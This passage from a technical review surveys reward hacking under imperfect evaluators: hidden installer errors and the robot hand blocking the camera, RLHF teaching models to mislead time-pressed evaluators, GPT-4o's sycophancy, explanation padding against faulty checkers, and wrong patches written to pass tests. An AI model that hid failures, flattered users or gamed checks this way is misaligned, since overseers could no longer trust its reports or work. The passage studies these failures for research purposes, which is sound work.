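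The two ways of installing CUDA differ only when the installation fails, so the switch comes where silence appears as bad as an error message. Hiding errors pays when $1 - p_H(5+r) > -4$, or

$$p_H < \frac{5}{5+r}.$$

With $r = 1$, training favours honest logging only if the person is more than 83 percent sure that silence means a hidden failure, and with $r = 20$ the threshold falls to 20 percent. But the penalty has no effect unless the person suspects a hidden failure, so someone who detests hidden failures but never suspects one will still reward them.

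Once the policy has learned to discard errors, every silent log conceals a failure. A person who knew this would have a suspicion of 1, and discarding errors would no longer help the policy. Lang and colleagues show that the apparent and true average returns are equal if the person knows the exact policy and reasons perfectly about it. They call this case unrealistic, and it is even less realistic when the policy changes throughout training.

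### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

Let $G$ be the true return of an attempt and $G_{\text{obs}}$ the return the person expects from what they observe. The overestimation and underestimation errors are

$$E^+ = \max(0,\, G_{\text{obs}} - G), \qquad E^- = \max(0,\, G - G_{\text{obs}}).$$

In the first table, the person overestimates the hidden failure by 3 and underestimates stopping by 3. Averaging the overestimates and underestimates over everything a policy $\pi$ might lead to gives $\bar E^+(\pi)$ and $\bar E^-(\pi)$. The average true return is $J(\pi)$, and the average apparent return is $J_{\text{obs}}(\pi)$.

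A policy shows deceptive inflation, relative to a reference policy, if it has both a higher average overestimate $\bar E^+$ and a higher apparent return $J_{\text{obs}}$. At a suspicion of 0.5, the policy that discards errors meets this definition relative to honest logging, because it raises the average overestimate from 0 to 1.5 and the apparent return from 3.5 to 4.5. The definition requires only false beliefs in the evaluator and a gain in apparent return, so a policy can meet it without any intention to deceive.

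A policy shows overjustification if both its $\bar E^-$ and its $J$ are lower than the reference's, meaning that the person underestimates the work less but the work is worse. Lang and colleagues compare this to a doctoral student who has an hour a week with an adviser and spends all of it describing last week's work. The adviser is better informed, but they have no time left to discuss what to do next.

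Theorem 4.5 in the paper connects these definitions to RLHF. It assumes that each state of the world always produces the same observation, that the person chooses in the way described above, that the learning algorithm doesn't account for what the person couldn't see, and that the number of comparisons is unlimited. Suppose one policy is optimal for the learned reward but not for the true reward, and a second is optimal for the true reward but not for the learned one. Then the first policy must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both relative to the second.

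The proof rests on an identity that follows from the definitions:

$$J_{\text{obs}}(\pi) = J(\pi) + \bar E^+(\pi) - \bar E^-(\pi).$$

The learned policy has a higher apparent return than the truly optimal one and a lower true return. The difference $\bar E^+ - \bar E^-$ must therefore be larger, so overestimation has risen, underestimation has fallen, or both. The theorem establishes that the person's errors must change in this way whenever RLHF goes wrong, but it doesn't measure how often that happens or how much return is lost.

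### Paying to look good

Raising the evaluator's suspicion above the threshold to fix the first failure can cause the second. Suppose CUDA installs successfully only one time in ten. The best policy is then to stop after the drivers, for a return of 1, since an honest attempt at CUDA averages −2.5. But to a person with a suspicion of 90 percent, stopping appears to be worth −4.4, because it looks like a hidden failure. The honest attempt still appears to be worth −2.5, so training selects it. The agent runs an installation that will probably fail, because the error message shows that it hid nothing. Lowering the suspicion below 83 percent only brings back the policy that discards errors. Whenever the chance of success is above zero but below one in three, no level of suspicion leads standard RLHF to the right policy.

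In a second example, silence has the opposite meaning. The agent has installed the programming language Python and can then install NumPy, a Python library for numerical work. By default, the log records only errors, so silence means either that NumPy installed correctly or that the agent never tried. A verbose option also records successes, but the person would rather not read the long log it produces. Relative to stopping after Python, a success with default logging is worth 5, a success with verbose logging is worth $5-r$, where $r$ is the penalty for the long log, and a failure is worth −1. If success and failure are equally likely and $r = 1$, default logging is the best choice, with an average value of 2, compared with 1.5 for verbose logging and 0 for stopping.

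If a person who sees a silent log thinks there is only a 10 percent chance that the installation succeeded, silence appears to be worth 0.5. Verbose logging then looks best, and the agent gives up some reward to provide proof that nobody wanted. If the person thinks the chance is 90 percent, silence appears to be worth 4.5, and the agent skips NumPy and gets credit for it. The agent switches from verbose logging to skipping NumPy at 30 percent. Default logging is never the best choice, whatever the person believes, because skipping NumPy guarantees a silent log, while trying to install it risks an error message.

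Lang and colleagues classify the policy that skips NumPy as overjustification as well as deceptive inflation. It counts as overjustification because the person sometimes underestimates an agent that uses default logging but never underestimates one that does nothing. The formal category is wider than its name suggests, because this agent justifies nothing.

### What a model of the person's beliefs can recover

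Part of the problem is that the learning algorithm treats a judgment of the log as a judgment of the events. If the algorithm were given exactly what the person believes after reading each possible log, it could search for returns that explain the person's choices given those beliefs. Theorem 5.2 in the paper describes how much this would recover.

Let $\mathbf{B}$ be a matrix with one row for each log, listing the probabilities the person gives to every possible course of events. Let $\mathbf{\Gamma}$ be the matrix that adds up the rewards of individual states into returns. With unlimited comparisons, the choices determine the return function up to a constant, which doesn't affect the best policy, and an element of

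$$\ker \mathbf{B} \cap \operatorname{im} \mathbf{\Gamma}.$$

The first set, the kernel of $\mathbf{B}$, contains every change to the returns that leaves the person's expected return unchanged for every log. The second, the image of $\mathbf{\Gamma}$, contains every change that could come from rewards on individual states. Lang and colleagues call the overlap the ambiguity. If it contains only zero, the person's choices provide enough information to find the best policy.

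This is true of NumPy. The algorithm can learn what stopping after Python is worth from comparisons between other logs. If silence appears to be worth 0.5 more than stopping after Python, and the person gives a quiet success a 10 percent chance, a quiet success must be worth 5. The algorithm can then work out that default logging is best.

In the CUDA example, a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the command would have discarded errors, and both versions are worth 11. If the person thinks the two versions are equally likely, the person's choices determine only the average of their values. Values of 1,011 for the version that discards errors and −989 for the version that keeps them would fit the choices just as well. An algorithm that inferred those values would learn to discard errors, even with a perfect model of the person's beliefs.

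Lang and colleagues tested both algorithms on a simulated person whose beliefs they set. They fitted a reward to the exact choice probabilities for 28 pairs of attempts, then computed the best policy for it. Standard RLHF chose the wrong policy in all four settings they report, and the version that modelled beliefs chose the right one in three. It failed with CUDA at even odds and a suspicion of 0.5, where it chose to discard errors because of the ambiguity. The researchers attribute one of its three successes, also in a CUDA case with ambiguity, to luck. When they varied the person's beliefs and the penalties, standard RLHF switched policies at the predicted points, apart from four settings in the NumPy example. These results confirm the algebra in simulations with a handful of states, without a language model or a real evaluator.

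### How well would designers have to know those beliefs?

Theorem 5.4 shows that if there is no ambiguity, a small enough error in the assumed beliefs causes only a proportionally small error in the inferred returns. But even a small error can change which behavior is rewarded. In the NumPy example, suppose the person gives a quiet success a 10 percent chance but the algorithm assumes 12.5 percent. It then infers that a quiet success is worth 4 instead of 5, which is no better than a verbose one. Any larger error in that direction brings back verbose logging.

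Real beliefs are also much harder to write down than a single probability. They differ from person to person, and nobody reading thousands of lines of logs forms a belief about the complete state of the computer. Lang and colleagues suggest modelling people's beliefs about the features that matter to them. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) develops this idea by representing a belief as a list of feature strengths. Precise modelling is still unrealistic, according to the paper, partly because nobody has an explicit list of the features a person uses.

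What evaluators hear about the system can also change their beliefs. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) primed people with different ideas of an agent's capabilities and found a statistically significant change in their preferences. Those beliefs were about what the agent could do, whereas the installer's evaluator is unsure what the installer did. Still, the result is evidence against treating an evaluator's beliefs as fixed, and it suggests that designers could improve feedback by giving evaluators accurate information about the system.

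Asking evaluators to choose between observations more cleverly isn't a general solution. Lang and colleagues construct a case in which two outcomes look identical and no rule for making those choices leads RLHF to the best policy.

A more dependable remedy is to show the evaluator more. If the installer's log also recorded each command, both examples would become fully observable, because no output after a command that discards errors would always mean failure, and no output after a default NumPy command would always mean success. In larger systems, complete records take too long to read, so Lang and colleagues suggest combining a few time-consuming full inspections with many quick partial ones. They also suggest letting the evaluator question the system about what happened, which raises the separate problem of rewarding a model for reporting what it did.

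### A hand in front of the camera

A real system produced deceptive inflation years before the term existed. In the RLHF experiments in OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), people compared short video clips of an agent's behaviour. The method worked well for behaviour that is easy to recognise but hard to define. It taught a simulated figure to do a backflip from about 900 comparisons, which took a person less than an hour.

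A robot that was supposed to grasp objects instead placed its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. The video corresponds to the installer's log, because a hand in front of the object looked the same as a hand around it, and the people judging assumed the robot had grasped it. OpenAI fixed this by adding thick white lines to the scene so that people could judge depth. This changed the observation and left the people's beliefs alone, which was practical because the designers knew exactly which fact was missing from the video.

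### Evaluators with three minutes to decide

Evaluators can also have all the evidence but too little time to use it. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training makes wrong answers harder to spot when time is short. In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and wrote an argument for its choice. Evaluators could read the passage and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the programming task, experienced student programmers had ten minutes to judge a program and could run their own tests on it.

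The researchers used three training rewards. Two were reward models for the reading task, one trained on people's judgments of similar arguments and the other on general chatbot preferences. The third, for programming, rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests, because a pilot study had found that people typically wrote two or three simple tests. Training barely changed how often the models were correct, but it changed the evaluators' judgments a lot.

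| Task and training reward | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Wrong outputs accepted before training | Wrong outputs accepted after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Evaluators spent at least as long on the trained models' outputs as on the originals, so carelessness doesn't explain the change. Before training, the reading model often contradicted itself when defending a wrong answer, and its invented evidence could be irrelevant. Afterwards its arguments were more consistent, and its invented evidence included convincing statistics. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read, so evaluators depended more on their own tests. Its faulty programs often passed all of those tests. A detector that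 reads a model's internal activations had been almost perfect on a model that researchers deliberately trained to write flawed code, but it did little better than guessing at finding these faulty programs.

Later work casts doubt on the reading results. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found that the training code cut each passage to at most 482 tokens (word fragments), although the average passage had about 5,000. Using GPT-4o as a judge, they estimated that this left 86 to 88 percent of examples without enough text to determine the answer. The reward models received none of the passage. Training could therefore reward little except how persuasive an argument sounded. When they re-ran the original code with the general reward model, the resulting policies answered with the same letter about 98 percent of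 the time.

The forum version of the critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?*, includes a reply from the original researchers. They explain that they withheld the passage from the reward model to imitate people who have no time to check a long text. But the evaluators in their study had the passage, though only for three minutes, so the reward model had less information than the people it represented.

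Chandna and colleagues then gave both the policy and the reward model the full passage, switched to a newer language model and let it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent during training. Another of their runs contradicts their conclusion that the missing text was entirely responsible for the original reward hacking. When they went back to the incomplete passage but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance and didn't fall as the reward rose, so the newer model or the added reasoning must account for part of the difference. They tested only one of the three training rewards and didn't repeat the study with human evaluators.

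The programming result holds up better. The code cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code, but Chandna and colleagues would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect. However, that experiment used a pair of tests as its reward rather than a preference model. The reading experiments are still informative about an extreme form of partial observability, in which the evaluator used for training has no evidence about the answer, but they are weak evidence about RLHF with a well-informed reward model.

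### Approval from ChatGPT's users

Chandna and colleagues don't dispute that training on approval creates an incentive to mislead. They distinguish hired annotators, who judge outputs for a developer, from users, who rate replies to their own questions, and they accept that training on users' feedback has caused this problem in real products.

OpenAI's experience in April 2025 shows how this can happen. On 24 and 25 April, the company released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI responded on 27 April by changing the model's standing instructions, and began restoring the previous version the next day.

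OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI calls this an early assessment. The update also changed how the model used memory and recent data, so it is uncertain how much the ratings contributed.

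A user who rates a reply can read all of it, so the conversation has no equivalent of the missing error message. But the user can't see how the advice will turn out, and a fuller transcript wouldn't help, since that evidence doesn't exist yet when the user gives the rating. In an earlier statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI blamed the model's sycophancy on too much focus on short-term feedback. *RLHS* (2025) calls this kind of problem human misprediction and distinguishes it from Lang and colleagues' partial observability, because the harm comes from what the user does after the conversation. It proposes simulating hindsight, so that feedback reflects a reply's likely consequences as well as its first impression.

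OpenAI's checks before release shared this weakness. In trials with a small number of users, the company looked at ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, all of which can favour a model that pleases people. Its other evaluations generally looked good, but none of the evaluations required for release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers reported that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because the users in the trial liked it. The company later called that decision wrong. It has since added sycophancy tests to its release process and committed to blocking a release based on testers' qualitative judgments, even when the user trials look good.

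## Explanations scored by seven faulty checkers: which errors training exploits

Measuring how much harm a faulty evaluator does requires the true reward of every output, which is rarely available for language models. Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, designed a task for which a program can compute the true reward. They made seven faulty versions of the program, each imitating a common way of building evaluators, and trained a model against each one. The correct version also scored every output, but its scores did not affect that training.

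### Naming the features behind a decision

The model has to explain why an access-control policy allowed or blocked a request, such as an AI agent's request to use a tool. Each request has ten features, including the tool, the user's role, the target domain and any earlier violations. The policy is an ordered list of rules, and the first matching rule determines the decision. The features have only 124,416 possible combinations, so a program can compute the decision for each.

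The program can therefore also compute which features mattered. A set of features is sufficient if their values settle the decision whatever the other features are. It is a minimal sufficient reason if no smaller part of it would be enough. Another fixed program extracts the features that the model's explanation cites. Precision $P$ is the share of cited features that belong to some minimal sufficient reason. Recall $R$ is the share of a minimal sufficient reason that the explanation covers, using whichever reason it covers best. The exact reward is

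$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R},$$

minus penalties for running too long or stating the wrong decision.

Three of the faulty checkers measure only part of this. The outcome-only checker rewards the right decision and ignores the reasons. The sufficiency checker measures the extent to which the cited features determine the decision, a standard measure in research on explanations. The recall-only checker ignores precision. The table shows how they score three explanations of a decision whose only minimal sufficient reason consists of three features.

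| The explanation cites | Exact reward | Outcome-only | Sufficiency | Recall-only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The three features | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Two of the three | 0.80 | 1 | Below 1 | 0.67 |
| The three and five others | 0.55 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The sufficiency and recall-only checkers both score the padded explanation above the incomplete one, although the incomplete one is better.

The remaining checkers misread the explanation or the policy. The noisy checker gets each feature wrong with a fixed probability, so it may count a cited feature as uncited or the reverse. The coarse checker can't tell related features apart, such as three flags describing the data in the request. The stale checker uses a policy with one rule missing. The last checker is a model judge, which replaces the program that extracts the cited features.

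### Auditing a checker before training

Arunkumar and colleagues first tested the checkers on explanations whose cited features they controlled, including faithful, incomplete and padded ones. They computed each checker's selection error and signed gap. Selection error is the probability that, of two explanations with different true rewards, the checker scores the worse one higher, with a tie counting as half. The signed gap is the average difference between the checker's score and the exact reward. A checker is optimistic if it scores above the exact reward on average, making the gap positive, and pessimistic if the gap is negative.

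Selection error matters because group-relative training compares outputs with one another. Scoring every output 0.3 too low doesn't change the advantages, but ranking a worse output above a better one reinforces the worse one. The outcome-only checker had a selection error of 0.504, about chance, because good and bad explanations can state the same decision.

The experiment trained a 4-billion-parameter language model that had already learned from example explanations. Its true reward started at 0.731 on 96 test requests, all from policies it never trained on. The table shows its true reward after 150 training steps, with two figures where the researchers did two runs. The stale checker's selection error is for the loss of its most influential rule, and the model judge's selection error comes from a separate audit on the training tasks.

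| Checker used in training | Selection error | Steps with no learning signal | Final true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0 | 11, 24 | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Coarse | 0.030 | 9, 12 | 0.844, 0.806 |
| Stale | 0.042 | 16, 4 | 0.875, 0.840 |
| Model judge | 0.090 | 26 | 0.865 |
| Noisy, 5% | 0.043 | 0 | 0.821 |
| Noisy, 15% | 0.143 | 0 | 0.678, 0.648 |
| Noisy, 30% | 0.308 | 0 | 0.641 |
| Outcome-only | 0.504 | 137 | 0.714 |
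| Recall-only | 0.132 | 75 | 0.692 |
| Sufficiency | 0.208 | 68, 51 | 0.667, 0.639 |

Training on the exact reward raised the true reward to 0.871 on average. In the first run with the sufficiency checker, the true reward fell to 0.667 while the checker's score was 0.940. The policy had learned to pad its explanations with extra features, citing 7.5 instead of about 6 in that run and 8.6 instead of about 5 in the second. The explanations also became shorter, so a length limit would not have caught the problem. The recall-only checker led to the same padding, which suggests that the problem isn't specific to one formula.

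The outcome-only checker gave the policy almost no training signal. The policy already stated the right decision nearly every time, so all the explanations in a group usually earned the same reward and had an advantage of zero. The final score of 0.714 is within measurement error of the starting score. But in one later run with different software, true reward fell as much with this checker as with the sufficiency checker, so a policy that gets little signal can still drift.

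The coarse, stale and model-judge checkers did little harm because they mostly ranked explanations in the right order. The stale checker's average scores fell to 0.619 and 0.458 by the end of its two runs, far below the true reward, yet both policies trained on it improved about as much as those trained on the exact reward.

With 15 or 30 percent random noise, the policy ended below its starting score, so Arunkumar and colleagues understate the harm when they describe noise as diluting the learning signal. The 30 percent run finished 0.230 below the average for runs trained on the exact reward, a slightly larger loss than the sufficiency checker's average of 0.218. The noise rates apply to each feature, so a 15 percent chance of misreading each of ten features affects about 80 percent of explanations. The noisiest checker gave a score of only 0.456 at the end of training, which would have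 warned a developer.

The researchers fitted a formula to the loss of true reward compared with exact training. The loss is roughly $1.81su$ for an optimistic checker and $0.77su$ for a pessimistic one, where $s$ is the selection error and $u$ is the fraction of steps that give a learning signal. With a selection error of 0.2 and a signal in half the steps, the loss would be 0.18 for the optimistic checker and 0.08 for the pessimistic one. They attribute the difference to the optimistic checker rewarding some bad behaviour that the policy can learn to produce, while the pessimistic one mostly withholds reward from good behaviour. The formula is based on only 13 runs, and $s$ was measured in an audit after those runs had finished.

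### How far the results carry

Arunkumar and colleagues repeated the experiment with different training software and added a second model, Phi-3.5-mini. The sufficiency checker again did worse than the exact reward in all 10 runs, by more than two standard errors in seven of them. But the loss was smaller, between 0.017 and 0.096, compared with 0.218 in the original experiment. None of the reasons they tested, including numerical precision and the number of trained parameters, explained the difference. Optimistic checkers still did more harm for a given selection error, by a factor of 3.2 compared with 2.3 originally, but the uncertainty interval runs from 1.0 to 10.5. The direction of the effect is therefore much better established than its size. All the models had 4 billion parameters or fewer, and all the runs used essentially the same training method.

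In a test on real access policies, the model that had learned to pad still did so, with a recall of 0.965 and a precision of 0.702. Yet its $F_1$ score of 0.779 was the highest in the test, though the differences between models were within the margin of error. The program computes $F_1$ exactly, but using it as the reward still depends on someone's judgment that it strikes the right balance between precision and recall.

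Most developers have no exact reward to audit their checkers against, but they can build test cases with known answers. *Where the Verifier Fails* (2026) describes rewriting a correct mathematical answer without changing its meaning, so a verifier that rejects the new version is wrong. A verifier is also wrong if it accepts a rewrite that changes the meaning. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) searches checking programs for bugs that let wrong outputs earn high rewards.

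An audit can find only the kinds of error its test cases cover. Arunkumar and colleagues' audit caught padding because they had included padded explanations. A checker's accuracy can also change as the policy improves. In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, Gupta and Joshi (2026) report that a checker working without reference answers rejected 68 percent of a weak model's wrong answers but only 17 percent of a stronger model's.

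### Is an imperfect verifier good enough?

Researchers disagree about how much verifier errors matter. If the errors are random, they shrink the learning signal by a factor called the Youden index,

$$J = 1 - \text{false acceptance rate} - \text{false rejection rate},$$

which is 0.7 here. Gupta and Joshi describe an analysis by Rad and colleagues in which learning slows in proportion to $J$, stops when $J$ is zero and reverses when it is negative.

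The optimistic side of the dispute usually cites *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye, 2026). The study trained Qwen3 8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, to write short Python programs. For each group of programs, there was a set probability that all the test results would be inverted. At rates up to 20 percent, the final reward stayed within 1 percentage point of training without noise, and at 30 percent it was about 2 points lower. The uncertainty interval at 20 percent includes a loss of almost 3 points.

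The way Plesner and colleagues added noise helps to explain the small losses. Inverting a group's rewards of 1, 1, 0 and 0 changes its advantages from +1, +1, −1 and −1 to −1, −1, +1 and +1. If this happens a fifth of the time, the average advantages are 0.6 times the originals and still have the right signs. When they instead inverted the results of individual programs, at a rate of 10 percent, the final reward was 0.863, compared with 0.883 for whole groups. Their title overstates their findings, because they don't claim a general tolerance threshold or robustness to persistent biases.

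In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) studied persistent errors by training models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756 with a checker that was exact except for one planted fault. Random errors mostly delayed learning. Some systematic false rejections had the same effect, including the rejection of every answer written in English. One model learned to answer in Chinese, and another learned to fool the language detector by filling its answers with repeated English words.

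Systematic false acceptances harmed training more. When the checker accepted any answer containing "Certainly", the policy added the word and kept doing mostly correct arithmetic, but it stopped improving too early. When the checker accepted any answer containing "python", the policy wrote Python-like code followed by an invented result, and its accuracy fell to almost zero.

Egashira and colleagues explain the difference with what they call conditional advantage, the average advantage that outputs containing the trigger would have under exact checking:

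$$C(t) = \frac{1}{|S_t|}\sum_{y_i \in S_t} A^*(y_i).$$

Here $S_t$ is the set of outputs containing trigger $t$, and $A^*(y_i)$ is the advantage of output $y_i$ under the exact checker. If the trigger is common at the start and $C(t)$ is negative, rewarding it reinforces bad work and performance collapses. If $C(t)$ is positive, rewarding the trigger also reinforces some good work, and performance tends to plateau. A rare trigger with a negative $C(t)$ usually disappears before the policy learns to exploit it.

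The initial error rate doesn't predict these outcomes. A checker that accepted any answer within a certain distance of the right one, above or below, caused a plateau. A checker that accepted errors on only one side let through half the range of errors, but the result was worse, probably because it pushed the policy to consistently overestimate or underestimate.

Mitsuhashi, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR*, found that random errors can also do lasting harm. They trained two small Qwen2.5 models on school arithmetic problems and flipped up to half of the "right" and "wrong" verdicts. They conclude that generating more answers per question can't make up for the errors, and that false rejections do more harm than false acceptances.

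Their results only partly support both conclusions. In an additional test, the larger model did better with 30 percent errors and 64 answers per question than with no errors and 4 answers. The equation they fitted to this model's final accuracy also predicts that, if the checker accepts no wrong answers, accuracy rises as the checker rejects more right ones, up to about 27 percent. For the smaller model, the corresponding equation predicts that accepting half of all wrong answers lowers final accuracy by 14 percentage points, while rejecting half of all right answers lowers it by 10. They ran each setting only once, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

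The distinction between random and systematic errors explains why Plesner and colleagues reached a more reassuring result than Egashira and colleagues. It can't explain why their result differs from that of Mitsuhashi and colleagues, who also used random errors. Mitsuhashi and colleagues used smaller models, flipped verdicts one answer at a time, and trained for a single pass through the data. They also used a drift penalty, which random errors make relatively stronger. At $J = 0.4$, the reward signal shrinks to 40 percent while the penalty stays the same, which has the same effect as making the penalty 2.5 times as large. The policy can then settle closer to its starting point, even with longer training.

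Systematic errors aren't always exploitable. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reports that incomplete code tests inflated the training reward without changing held-out accuracy. How much harm an error does depends largely on whether the policy can find a behaviour that triggers it, and on how good that behaviour is otherwise.

### Over-optimising a learned reward model

Learned reward models also make systematic errors. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured what happens as a policy is optimised against one. Collecting enough human judgments would have been too expensive, so a reward model with 6 billion parameters labelled 100,000 pairs of outputs in place of people. The study trained smaller reward models on these labels, then optimised policies against the smaller models' scores, using the large model's score as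 the true reward.

They compared reinforcement learning with best-of-$n$ sampling, which generates $n$ outputs and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward. With $d = \sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{init}})}$ as the distance from the starting model, the gain in true reward followed

$$R_{\text{bon}}(d) = d(\alpha_{\text{bon}} - \beta_{\text{bon}}\, d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha_{\text{RL}} - \beta_{\text{RL}} \log d).$$

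In both formulas, $\alpha$ represents the early gains and $\beta$ the decline that follows as optimisation continues. For best-of-$n$, the true reward peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. For reinforcement learning, it peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ and returns to its starting value at about 2.7 times that distance.

The divergence for best-of-$n$ is $\log n - (n-1)/n$. If $\alpha$ were 1 and $\beta$ were 0.25, the true reward would peak at $d = 2$, a divergence of 4, which corresponds to choosing the best of about 150 outputs. Choosing from more outputs would raise the proxy reward and lower the true one. Gao and colleagues proposed the best-of-$n$ formula using data up to $n = 1{,}000$ and then confirmed it up to $n = 60{,}000$.

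Larger reward models and more training comparisons led to higher true rewards. A policy with 6 billion parameters reached its peak true reward at almost the same divergence as one with 1.2 billion. A comparison of two sizes is weak evidence about language models in general, however, and Pan and colleagues found that larger policies exploited faulty rewards more. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods that learn from comparisons without a separate reward model. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) examines how far a policy should be allowed to move, given the number of comparisons used to train its reward model.

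### When drift penalties and early stopping help

A drift penalty limits $d$, so it can keep a policy near the peak of Gao and colleagues' curve. In their experiments, adding the penalty was equivalent to stopping training earlier, because the true reward depended only on how far the policy had moved. They caution that this result may be sensitive to the training settings.

Whether limiting the distance is enough depends on how large the proxy's errors can be. Suppose the proxy is the true reward plus an independent error, both normally distributed with equal variance. On average, half of any increase in the proxy is then an increase in the true reward, so the true reward never falls. It did fall in Gao and colleagues' experiments, so their reward models must have had errors of another kind.

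*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) distinguishes errors by how quickly large ones become rare. If they become rare quickly (light-tailed errors), weakening the penalty for drifting from the starting model lets the best policy reach an arbitrarily high true reward. But some policies earn an arbitrarily high proxy reward while doing no better than the starting model when large errors become rare only slowly (heavy-tailed errors).

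This can happen even when the proxy is closely correlated with the true reward. Suppose an error larger than $t$ occurs once in $t^3$ outputs, independently of the true reward. If the true reward has ten times the variance of the error, the correlation between proxy and true reward is 0.95. Errors above a million occur once in $10^{18}$ outputs, too rarely to show up in a sample. If a policy learns to produce such an error once in every thousand outputs and otherwise behaves as before, its average proxy reward rises by more than 1,000 and its true reward doesn't change, yet its divergence from the starting model is only about 0.03. With normally distributed errors of the same variance, the same divergence could raise the average error by only about 0.2.

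A different measure of distance would detect this policy. The chi-squared divergence squares the ratio between new and old probabilities before averaging, so large increases in rare outputs count heavily. Here it is about $10^{12}$. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a policy with chi-squared divergence $\chi^2$ can raise the average error by at most

$$\sqrt{\chi^2 \cdot \mathrm{Var}(\text{error})},$$

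as long as the variance, measured on the starting model's outputs, is finite. Limiting this divergence therefore limits the harm from heavy tails, but it also holds back good outputs that were rare at the start.

The reward models that Kwa and colleagues examined had errors consistent with light tails. A pass-or-fail reward can't have heavy-tailed errors, because no error is larger than 1. Even when errors are light-tailed, a drift penalty does little to discourage a shortcut that the policy already takes fairly often.

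Early stopping helps only if the policy improves before it gets worse and someone can tell when the decline starts. Where the true reward rises and then falls, as in Gao and colleagues' curves, a developer can keep the best version of the policy by occasionally measuring the true reward on a small sample. Stopping earlier doesn't help with the plateaus in Egashira and colleagues' results, where the true reward stops rising but never falls.

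Egashira and colleagues tried training on a few accurate judgments instead. When they used the exact checker in one step out of ten, runs that would have plateaued were only delayed, but preventing collapse required it in every second step. In most cases the policy kept using the trigger and learned to combine it with correct arithmetic. Because the faulty checker then accepted every answer, it gave no learning signal, and the policy learned only from the steps with the exact checker.

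## Code rewarded for passing tests

Software looks like an easy case for reward training because a computer can run a program and check what it does. Many training tasks come from open-source projects, where a user reports a problem (an issue), a developer proposes a code change (a pull request) and the project's maintainers merge it. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) describes a pipeline that turns such histories into tasks. It splits a merged change into the developer's fix (the reference patch) and the accompanying tests, then restores the project to its earlier state. The tests must fail on the old code and pass with the reference patch. The policy writes its own patch and earns the reward if the tests pass.

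Tests that can tell one broken program from one correct one may still misjudge other programs a policy might write. A policy can pass by writing incorrect code, by writing working code that no maintainer would want, or by interfering with the tests. More testing helps mainly with incorrect code.

### Wrong programs that pass

Programming-contest problems give the cleanest measurements because they usually have a few public tests and a larger hidden set. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (Xu, He and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, on problems from three collections. It used the public tests as the evaluator and the full test set to decide which programs were really correct. CodeContests problems had an average of 1.9 public tests out of 12, and LiveCodeBench problems had 2.6 out of 40. The last column of the table is calculated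 from the other two.

| Collection | Wrong programs that the public tests caught | Wrong programs among those that passed | Correct programs among all attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeContests | 91.3% | 20.7% | About 25% |
| LiveCodeBench | 89.2% | 24.0% | About 26% |
| TACO | 87.9% | 64.5% | About 6% |

TACO's tests catch nearly as large a share of wrong programs as the others do, but a much larger share of the programs that pass are wrong because its problems are harder. Of 100 attempts at TACO, about 6 are correct, and 11 of the 94 wrong ones pass, so most of the reward goes to wrong code. Of 100 attempts at CodeContests, about 25 are correct, and only 6 or 7 wrong ones pass. Tests that are adequate for a strong policy can therefore be misleading for a weak one. An 8-billion-parameter version of the model had similar shares of wrong programs among its passes (19.7, 25.9 and 66.8 percent).

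Real software projects rarely have a second, fuller set of tests to compare with. Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, instead had a language model try to write patches that passed the tests without solving the issue. The study used 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 issues from open-source Python projects. For each task, the model saw the issue, the tests and the first 30 lines of the reference patch. Rajan then ran each patch that passed and the reference patch on 6 to 12 inputs to see whether they behaved differently.

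With Claude Sonnet 4 as the attacker, 22.4 percent of the tasks accepted a patch that behaved differently from the reference. An earlier version of the study gave 28.6 percent, but on three of its 14 vulnerable tasks the attacker had reproduced the real fix. With the newer Claude Sonnet 5.5, the share rose to 57.8 percent, or 32.0 percent when the attacker couldn't see any of the reference patch. The tests were the same in every case, so the share depends on the attacker as much as on the tests.

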